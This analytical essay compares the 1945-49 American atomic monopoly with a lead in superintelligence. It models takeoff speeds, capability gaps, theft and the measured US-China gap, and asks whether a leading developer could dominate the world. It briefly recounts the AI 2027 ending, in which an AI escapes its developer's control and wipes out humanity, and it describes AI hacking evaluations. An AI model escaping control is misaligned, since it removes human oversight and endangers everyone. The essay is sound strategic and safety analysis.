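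Even victory under these plans would not have given the United States domination. According to Condit, the planners wanted to push the Soviet Union back at least to its 1939 borders and make it give up aggression. Under NSC 20/4, a directive that President Truman approved in November 1948, they did not have to plan for unconditional surrender or an occupation. Under OFFTACKLE, just returning to Western Europe would have taken about two years and 41 American divisions.

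### What the monopoly obtained

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all the world's atomic resources, including the American arsenal, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and it objected to the inspections. The talks ended in deadlock. The authority would have resembled one of Bostrom's milder singletons, limited to a single technology. The United States could not get it established even by offering to surrender its monopoly. Soviet leaders had little reason to accept a permanent disadvantage when they expected to have their own bomb.

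The monopoly also did not loosen Soviet control of Eastern Europe. The Soviet army had occupied much of the region by the end of the war. By 1948, communists loyal to Moscow ruled Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. The United States protested, but it would have had to threaten war to reverse these takeovers, and its planners expected such a war to begin with the loss of Western Europe.

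The evidence from the Berlin blockade is more mixed. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The United States and its allies then supplied the city by air until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949. Soviet forces could have shot down the transport planes but did not, and fear of atomic attack may be one reason. If so, the monopoly helped the United States hold a position it already had. But the monopoly had not deterred the blockade, which ended mainly because of the airlift.

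### Proposals to use the monopoly while it lasted

If the American lead was going to expire, one option was to use it while it lasted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) states that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, "ordinarily a staunch pacifist", proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. His actual proposal was more conditional. In a 1946 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell argued that only an international government with a monopoly of serious weapons could permanently prevent great wars. He said the Western powers should invite the Soviet Union to join one and, if it refused, put pressure on it even at the risk of war. He thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly give in.

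Two years later Russell was less hopeful. In a private letter of May 1948, he doubted that the Soviet Union would yield without a war, which he expected to devastate Western Europe but still thought worth fighting. He later denied that he had ever supported preventive war, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview, explaining that a threat is useless from someone unwilling to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues omit the ultimatum and the world government, but they are right that he was willing to accept an atomic war to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a nuclear rival. The word "pacifist" also needs qualifying, since he had supported the war against Hitler.

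Truman's government rejected the idea of starting a war, and NSC 20/4 told officials to pursue American aims by other means. The war plans had already exposed the military objections, which were that the United States had too few bombs to force a surrender and that Soviet armies could take Western Europe in reply. NSC 68, the government's secret policy review of April 1950, repeated both objections. It added that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that even a victory would do little to win the contest of ideas with communism.

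Public opinion limited the use of the bomb even in self-defence. Americans had demanded that their army come home quickly after 1945, and they were unlikely to welcome a new war against a recent ally. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief military aide, would not let HALFMOON become the main short-range war plan because he had no assurance that anyone would authorise the use of atomic bombs.

### The Soviet bomb

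Soviet spies shortened the monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

The stolen information could not have saved the Soviet Union much more time, because its scientists still had to find uranium, build a reactor and separate plutonium from the reactor's fuel. A shortage of uranium was for a time their main obstacle. They also had their own programme, which began during the war, and they checked the stolen information by experiment. Some of the most useful information was public. The destruction of Hiroshima had proved that the weapon worked, and only days later the American government published a general account of how it had made the bomb.

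The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. An American leader who had planned to exploit the monopoly in what were expected to be its last years would have found that it was already over.

### The arsenals after 1949

The following decades are the clearest test of the reply that only the gap matters, because both sides' arsenals became vastly more destructive. According to the Department of Energy, the American arsenal's explosive power rose from about 4 megatons in 1949 to about 20,500 in 1960, nearly 5,000 times as much. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, gives the number of warheads on each side, using the higher count for the early American stockpile.

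| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 74 | 364 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 | 15 | 2,857 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 | 13 | 18,829 |
| 1965 | 31,982 | 6,129 | 5 | 25,853 |

This case supports part of the reply. The United States of 1960 could have destroyed any country of 1945 without fear of retaliation, but it could not dominate the Soviet Union of 1960, because its power over a rival depended on the rival's ability to retaliate.

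The American lead in warheads grew about seventyfold between 1950 and 1965, but over the same period the United States became less able to attack the Soviet Union safely. That counts against measuring the gap by the difference in warheads. The ratio fell, as it should have if the ratio form is right, but the ratio is not enough either. Suppose the leader has five bombs and its rival has one. The leader risks losing a city. If both sides have 6,000 times as many, the ratio is still five to one, but the leader risks losing everything, even though, according to the reply, multiplying both arsenals by the same number should change nothing. In the contest function, the exponent m had fallen, meaning that a given superiority was worth less than before. The Soviet Union was protected by an absolute quantity, the number of its weapons that could still reach American cities after an American attack.

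The Soviet Union later overtook the United States in number of warheads. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) puts the American peak at 31,255 warheads in 1967, and Discover's *Numbers* puts the Soviet arsenal at about 45,000 in 1986. This lead gave the Soviet Union no more control over the United States than the earlier American lead had given the United States over the Soviet Union.

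Technological leads were no more useful. Norris lists several that the United States held, including the hydrogen bomb, lighter warheads, longer-range missiles and greater accuracy, and concludes that the Soviet Union matched them all before the United States could take advantage. The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear weapon nine months later and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

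### Too small a gap or too little will

Wu takes the American failure to dominate as evidence that the gap was too small. The war plans support this for the years up to 1949. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, so the ratio in bombs was infinite, but war depends on total military strength, and the Soviet Union was ahead on land in Europe. The atomic bomb was not yet powerful or plentiful enough to cancel that advantage, and four years was too short to change that at the pace the United States chose.

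The United States chose this pace, however, which is the best argument for the other reading. It built only four bombs in 1947, 123 in 1949 and more than 7,000 in 1960, according to the Department of Energy. Truman kept military spending low, and the Joint Chiefs had to design OFFTACKLE around his budget. The decision to create a strong atomic striking force came only at the end of 1947, and its purpose was to deter war (Moody 1995, *Building a Strategic Air Force*). A government bent on conquest would have started in 1945, kept its army in Europe and built bombs as fast as it could. Nobody knows how many it would have had by 1949. The gap was therefore too small partly because the United States did not try to widen it.

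The years just after the monopoly are better evidence of whether the United States was willing to use its nuclear advantage to impose its will. By 1953 it had 1,436 warheads to the Soviet Union's 120, by CNDP's figures, and Soviet bombers could barely reach American cities. It could have done far more damage than in 1949 and suffered little at home, though its European allies would have suffered a great deal, and it did not attack. From 1950 to 1953 it also fought North Korea and China, which had no nuclear weapons, and accepted a stalemate without using its own. Fear of a wider war and the objections of allies contributed to that restraint, but a country determined to impose its will would have acted differently.

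The United States' inability to dominate the world is therefore enough to explain why it didn't do so up to 1949. Its reluctance to try explains more in the early 1950s. By the 1960s, Soviet retaliation would have stopped even a willing American leader. Americans were also reluctant because trying would have meant millions of deaths and probably the loss of Western Europe. Their restraint is little evidence of how a dictator who accepted such losses would act, or a democracy that could get its way with far fewer.

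### Comparison with a lead in AI

A lead in AI would share some weaknesses of the atomic monopoly. Success would show rivals that it can be done, spies could again shorten the lead, and intelligence services could again misjudge how long it will last. The leader would also need time to turn a technical success into usable forces, as the United States did when it had more bombers than atomic bombs.

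Each atomic bomb needed its own plutonium or uranium, which is why the arsenal grew so slowly. By contrast, a developer that has trained an AI system can immediately copy the software onto every suitable chip it controls. A superintelligence could therefore spread through the leader's own forces far sooner than the bomb did, though chips and electricity would limit how many copies could run. Copying also makes theft more dangerous to the leader. Fuchs could give away the bomb's design but not a supply of plutonium, whereas a thief who takes the files of a trained AI system needs only the hardware to run it.

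An atomic bomb does not help its owner invent the next weapon. American scientists had to invent the hydrogen bomb themselves, while Soviet scientists worked on the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation. If they are right, the leader could use its first success to widen its lead, and rivals might not catch up with each advance as the Soviet Union did. The atomic case offers no evidence about a lead that grows in this way.

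They also distinguish two levels of superiority. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn deterrence and leave rivals at the state's mercy. The atomic bomb gave the United States neither, even while no other country had one. It was useful mainly for destroying cities or threatening to, and Truman's government was unwilling to destroy Soviet cities just to get its way over Poland or Hungary. An AI that could disable a rival's power grid or win its markets would let a state coerce that rival without mass killing, which would remove much of the reluctance that restrained the United States.

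However, the leader in superintelligence would start from a worse position than the United States did in 1945. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs then, whereas Russia and China now have nuclear forces designed to survive an attack and strike back.

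## A lead of months during an intelligence explosion

The Soviet Union took four years to match the atomic bomb and three to match the hydrogen bomb. In AI, a lead of a few months might be enough if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. The idea of such an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work.

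### Bostrom on the speed of takeoff

Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. In *Superintelligence* he writes its speed as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement increases the effort available for the next. Progress then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast as the effort. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might even fall, for example if a developer could quickly add hardware or lacked only one key insight.

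Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Whether a project can dominate depends on how the takeoff's length compares with the project's lead. If the takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is a month behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it lasts twenty years, a month's lead is trivial, and several projects go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could lead to either outcome.

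Most recent forecasts predict a moderate takeoff. In the researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 model, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, about three years pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do them all. AI that is clearly superhuman follows within another year. AI researchers are divided on whether there will be an explosion at all. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41 to 60% chance of being broadly correct, the same as in the 2016 survey.

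### Kokotajlo's thirty years

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a single project could take over the world even without a fast takeoff. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's forecast that the transition will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects sharing in the progress. He still put the chance that one project could take over at 30% or more.

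He starts from the claim that at several times in the last 300 years, a 30-year lead would have been enough. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. These comparisons are hypothetical, because no country ever had such a lead over all the others. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, he reasons, the necessary lead shrinks from 30 years to between about four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

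Kokotajlo argues that secrecy could let one project get that far ahead, even though the rest of the world combined does more research. Each project can use public knowledge plus its own secret discoveries, so the project with the most secrets makes discoveries a little faster than any other single project, and its lead in discoveries grows. In his scenario the front-runner starts a year ahead, and spying, leaks and sales cut this to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but by his own multiplier they are worth only 5 to 50. More than half of that range falls short of the 30 years he needs.

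Kokotajlo himself later found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, it is as if most of the acceleration came from a wind pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the lead in time shrinks sharply.

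How much faster research helps the leader depends on whether the extra discoveries are secret. Suppose that research yields 100 ideas a year, the leader is one year (100 ideas) ahead, and domination requires a 30-year lead (3,000 ideas). Research then speeds up a hundredfold, to 10,000 ideas a year. By Kokotajlo's reasoning, domination now requires a lead of only 0.3 years, but that is still 3,000 ideas. If the extra progress is public, the leader still has only its 100 secret ideas, now equal to less than four days of research, and is no closer to domination than before. If each side makes its own discoveries in secret and the leader stays a full year ahead, it has 10,000 secret ideas, over three times what it needs.

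A general acceleration therefore doesn't help the leader unless the leader produces much of it. Kokotajlo concluded that spreading progress over many projects makes a decisive advantage much less likely. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start could probably gain one, though this figure is a guess. Leading AI companies now publish little about how they train their models, so each company's progress depends more on its own research.

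### From lead time to gap

Suppose the leader and its rival follow the same curve, with the rival a fixed time behind. If the doubling time is constant, the ratio between them stays constant too, at 2^(lead / doubling time). A four-month lead therefore gives a ratio of 2 to 1 if the doubling time is four months, and 16 to 1 if it is one month.

Growth might also keep accelerating. In one of the curves that Ord (2026) sets out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubling a system's capability makes it improve four times as fast. Capability is then inversely proportional to the time left before the curve becomes vertical. Ord's example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI taking over the work of speeding up computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the faster AI needs only one year for the second and six months for the third, and the curve becomes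 vertical after four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, and the model would stop being accurate before then.

On this curve the ratio is (time left + lead) / time left, so a four-month lead matters little at first and a great deal near the end.

| Growth of capability | Moment | Ratio with a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every four months | any | 2 to 1 |
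| Doubles every month | any | 16 to 1 |
| 1 / (time left) | twelve months left | 1.33 to 1 |
| 1 / (time left) | one month left | 5 to 1 |
| 1 / (time left) | one week left | 18 to 1 |
| Doubles every month, then flattens | rival at 1% of the ceiling | 14 to 1 |
| Doubles every month, then flattens | rival at 50% of the ceiling | 1.9 to 1 |
| Doubles every month, then flattens | rival at 90% of the ceiling | 1.1 to 1 |

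Ord also describes growth that accelerates forever without becoming vertical. Suppose capability squares every four months. A leader four months ahead might have 100 units to its rival's 10, and four months later it would have 10,000 to the rival's 100. The ratio has grown from 10 to 100, although the lead is still four months.

Ord considers exponential growth more likely than a vertical curve. Each AI system helps to build the next, and he calls the time this takes the generation time. A vertical curve requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, but training a model or making a chip probably takes some minimum time. Once the generation time stops shrinking, growth becomes a steady exponential if each generation improves on the last by the same percentage. The ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's then stops growing, though it may already be large. If each generation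 is 10% better and takes four months, a four-month lead makes the leader 10% more capable. If each generation takes a week, the same lead is 17 generations, which makes the leader five times as capable.

Progress may eventually level off at a ceiling, as in the last three rows of the table. The leader reaches it first, and the rival then narrows the gap. In this example the ratio between them falls from 14 to 1 to less than 2 to 1 in under seven months, so the leader would have to exploit its superiority quickly. But the two might have different ceilings. Ord lists limits set by training data, hardware, the type of algorithm or the system that began the process. A rival with worse data or older chips could stop improving at a lower capability, and the gap would then remain.

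### Months in Aschenbrenner and AI 2027

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War is about a lead of one to three years. In *Situational Awareness* he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a two-year lead equals 20 years of progress, which fits the comparison, but a four-month lead equals just over three. For a four-month lead to equal 20 years, the rate would have to be 60 years of progress per year.

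He relies on a different argument for a lead of months. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate AI at roughly human level from AI far above it. The first superintelligences might then be enough for domination by themselves, even before being widely deployed, because they could shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking or direct small drone swarms against its leaders. This requires the curve to be very steep just above human level, and the side that is ahead must be ready to strike within weeks of getting there.

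Aschenbrenner also wants a long lead for safety. He suggests a developer might have to pause for six months during the explosion to make sure it can control its systems. A developer that was four months ahead would end up two months behind after such a pause. If capability doubled every month, it would go from having 16 times its rival's capability to having a quarter of it. A short lead may therefore be enough to tempt a developer to try for domination without giving it time to check that it, rather than the AI, would be in control.

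*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, follows such a race month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of the other American companies. During 2027 its AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence. Chinese spies steal one of its models early that year, and by the autumn its Chinese rival is about two months behind. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain refuses to slow down and loses control of its AI, which later wipes out humanity.

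*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. It also found that the top American companies were zero to two months apart, rather than the three to nine months in the scenario. In the same assessment, Kokotajlo expected the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence to last about a year, and his co-author Eli Lifland expected about two years. Two months is a sixth of the shorter takeoff and a twelfth of the longer, so on these forecasts several companies would go through most of the takeoff at the same time.

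If capability doubles every month, a two-month lead still means a 4 to 1 ratio in capability. A reader of the assessment questioned whether any company leads overall, since each is ahead in different areas. If none does, there is no single ratio to calculate.

### A ratio of capability is not a ratio of power

Any such ratio also depends on the scale. In chess, a player rated 2,800 on the Elo scale beats a player rated 2,400 about 90% of the time. The stronger player's rating is only 1.17 times as high, but as Ord explains, Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and on that measure the stronger player is ten times as strong. Similarly, a system that succeeds at 99.9% of its tasks goes ten times as long between failures as one that succeeds at 99%, yet it completes less than 1% more of them. A leader that is "16 times as capable" on some AI measure may therefore have 16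 times the military power of its rival, or hardly any more.

Progress could also be narrow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish abilities that help improve AI from those useful in the rest of the economy. AI might become extremely good at optimising software, where a computer can check the result, while improving slowly at messier work. Even so, they warn that small differences in developers' technical skill could lead to large differences in their power.

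To turn AI into military force, the leader usually has to design a weapon, build prototypes, test them, set up production and train the people or machines that will use it. The United States chose its design for the F-35 fighter in 2001 and declared the first squadron ready for combat in 2015. Britain ordered the P-51 Mustang in 1940, and it flew within about six months but entered combat only in 1942. Superintelligence could greatly shorten the design work and replace some tests with simulation, but it would still need materials, machine tools and experiments. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production.

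Aschenbrenner admits there would be many "frictions" of this kind, but expects robots to overcome them by building more robot factories. The speed of that growth would matter as much as the speed of AI research. Suppose each side's robot factories double every year, which would be extraordinarily fast, and the rival starts expanding four months after the leader. The leader would then have only 1.26 times as many factories, however far ahead its AI was.

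Cyberattacks largely avoid this problem because software doesn't have to be manufactured. A leader might also use existing weapons better or persuade people to act for it. A leader that has to manufacture new equipment needs a lead of years, so the case for a decisive lead of months depends mostly on attacks that need little of it.

### Theft, copying and close rivals

Theft could quickly wipe out a lead. Aschenbrenner fears that China will steal an automated AI researcher from an American company and use it to start its own intelligence explosion. China might even finish first if it were less cautious than the United States. Rendall and colleagues cite other analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

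Kokotajlo replied to this objection in 2019 that spies and leakers would not speed up along with the research, because they would still be people in human institutions. If secrets leaked once a year, the leader would make far more progress between leaks. This reply works for discoveries that leak one at a time, but less well for a trained model, which a thief can take whole. The leader's remaining protection is then hardware, since a thief with half as many chips can run only half as many copies of the model and may fall behind again.

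Rivals can also copy legally, by studying products and hiring away staff. A company can stop rivals from studying its best models by keeping them secret, but it then gives up the income from selling access. Kokotajlo answered that investors would support a secret project for years. This is still plausible, since Cunningham and colleagues find that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. But the sums are now far larger than in 2019, and investors may want to see products before they provide that much money.

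Several developers just behind the leader could join forces. Kokotajlo doubts they would do it well, because he thinks AI progress depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would be another project that could gain a decisive advantage. But progress also depends heavily on computing power, and companies can pool chips more easily than talent. If a broad coalition of companies or states came out ahead, that would not confirm that the first developer gains world domination.

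Diminishing returns might keep the gap small. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort, because the easiest ideas are found first. A shortage of chips for experiments may also slow AI research. Some new algorithms help only in larger training runs, so a developer whose AI found a year's worth of them in a month might have to wait for more hardware to benefit, and its rivals could catch up in the meantime. One reply is that a short burst of progress could be enough if the leader can use it at once, which again favours cyberattacks over anything that has to be manufactured.

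### Evidence in 2026 that AI is speeding up AI research

AI already does some of the work of improving AI. Whether this has become self-sustaining is a harder question. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their model this happens if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1.

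They set the return to research at 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. This makes the last term about 6.5, so the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

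Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably exaggerated the gain, which would make the shortfall larger.

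Their threshold is also uncertain. They mention another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research resources still only triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point, so the 9% would be enough. If the engineers' true gain was only twofold, the 9% drops to about 4%, which is below the threshold on either estimate. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop has not yet become self-sustaining.

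Other evidence suggests that the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those of its researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, against 50% for the 2025 models. Both companies were reporting on themselves, and neither figure measures how much faster AI improves as a result.

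Productivity surveys can also overstate how much AI speeds up research. A randomised trial by the research organisation METR found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. AI Futures Project cites a survey of Anthropic staff that found a median twofold speed-up in coding, but infers a much smaller speed-up for AI research as a whole, because faster coding doesn't supply more chips for experiments. *AI 2027* projected that research on AI software would run 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026.

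Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because growth may later stall or accelerate. But he points out that rapid progress doesn't require an explosion. If AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, developers would make a decade of progress each year.

The capability gap also depends on the size of the speed-up. If capability doubles every four months and a rival is four months behind, the leader's advantage is 2 to 1. If both sides then get the same speed-up, with the rival getting it four months after the leader, a twofold speed-up raises the ratio to 4 to 1 and a tenfold speed-up raises it to about 1,000 to 1. The highest figure in these surveys is Anthropic's fourfold, which describes how productive engineers felt they were rather than how fast AI was improving.

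## The measured gap between the United States, China and other countries

The leading American companies are at most a couple of months apart, but the gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranks models on its Capabilities Index and finds that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese developers have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months. If capability doubles every four months, a seven-month lead makes the leader about 3.4 times as capable as the follower.

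Other measurements from 2026 range from near equality to a wide American lead. Stanford University's annual AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (Business Today, 2026). In October, Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, came to a similar view after comparing scores on LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks (*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, The Business Times, 2026). In late November, however, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Chinese models were far behind American ones on the Intelligence Index, compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis.

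Some estimates compare closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares them using Epoch AI's general index. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well the models can hack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the October result from Epoch's own hacking index.

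| Comparison | Period | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general ability | average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| Open Chinese models and closed models, hacking | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
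| Best Chinese and American models, AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% | Business Today |
| Best Chinese and American models, LiveBench | October 2026 | 3% | The Business Times |
| Best Chinese and American models, Artificial Analysis | November 2026 | 47 points against 65 | Tom's Hardware |

### Why the measures disagree

A test that is too easy makes every good model look alike. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven Chinese and American models to build the same online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, so the test revealed hardly any difference in ability, although it did reveal large differences in price.

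LiveBench is harder, but its top scores are also close together. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, which is Lea's 3% gap. DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more marks than Anthropic's (18.9 against 16.6). Only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, including one that measures how often a model invents facts. These tests explain some of the 18-point difference in its index.

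The 2.7% gap in the AI Index is harder to interpret. The previous year's edition compared the two countries by their models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers. If the 2.7% is a difference in these ratings, which work like chess ratings, it is about 40 points in 1,500, and people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. These preferences are weak evidence of how well models do long programming or hacking tasks, which matter more for military power. Using preference ratings may also explain why the Index found that the lead had switched repeatedly between the two countries since early 2025, while American models led throughout on Epoch's index.

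Lead times are easier to compare, but they depend on which older model counts as the follower's equal. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. The lead is five months if measured from the release of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher, and more than eight months if measured from that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored slightly lower. Both intervals are longer than the four-month average that Edwards and Emberson report. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi also includes the scores of GPT-5 and of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 recommends fitting smooth curves to both countries' results so that the estimate depends less on any single release.

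Public tests probably understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that private tests put open models almost twice as far behind as public tests do. Part of that difference may arise because people who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

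Release dates can also understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) adds two months to the lead for this reason, though the figure is one author's personal estimate.

The gap between open and closed models only roughly matches the gap between China and the United States, though people also tend to treat them as the same. Most leading Chinese companies publish their best models and most American ones don't, but Alibaba sells access to some of its Qwen models without publishing them, and Google and OpenAI have published smaller models. In the spring of 2026 the distinction mattered little among the best Chinese models, where the open Kimi K2.6 scored 2.5 points more than Alibaba's closed Qwen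 3.6 Plus. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, open models would fall further behind even if China did not.

Some of these problems make the American lead look larger than it is, but the most serious ones make it look smaller. A lag of six to nine months in late 2026 is more believable than a difference of 3%.

### Computing power and export controls

The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in scores. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the global performance of clusters of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, and China had 15%, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. That is a ratio of 5 to 1. The gap between the leading companies is wider. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese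 ones, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the ratio between ten and a hundred, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

IFP calculates that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. The measured lead is half as long, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation, the training of a model on the output of a stronger one. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on distillation.

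Followers can also work out a leader's methods from public information. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without the benefit of following a leader closely.

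If that is right, an American developer that shared nothing could roughly double its lead over China. The estimate rests on little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's published experiments with distilling its own model R1. It also implies that China cannot take the lead by copying alone.

Even if Chinese models matched American models on every benchmark, the gap in computing power would still matter, because chips limit how many copies of a model a country can run. A country with 16 times as many chips could put about 16 times as many equally efficient AI workers into its laboratories, factories and armed forces. A small lead in quality is also worth less to a country that can't run many copies.

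Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Lea cites China's progress as a reason to doubt that these controls work. But RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect a single training run less than a whole industry, because a company can gather enough chips for one good model while the country remains short of them. RAND also criticises American officials for taking months to close loopholes. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and wants tighter ones, but it competes with the companies they restrict. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that a shortage of capital also constrains Chinese labs.

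By November 2026 the controls seemed to be having more effect. The US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, had reportedly delayed its releases. American companies had also made distillation harder. Anthropic claims to have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around its defences. Tom's Hardware estimates the gap could grow to nine months. China's own chips are not yet a good substitute for Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

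### Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic, an American company, briefly had a capability that no rival had shown. Its Claude Mythos Preview was far better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, including large technology companies and maintainers of widely used software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers did.

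AISI had tested AI models for hacking ability since 2023, and it considered Mythos Preview's improvement among the largest it had seen. Its tests include short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and simulated attacks on whole networks. One simulation has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. But the simulated networks have no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty, so success in them does not show that an AI could break into a well-defended military network.

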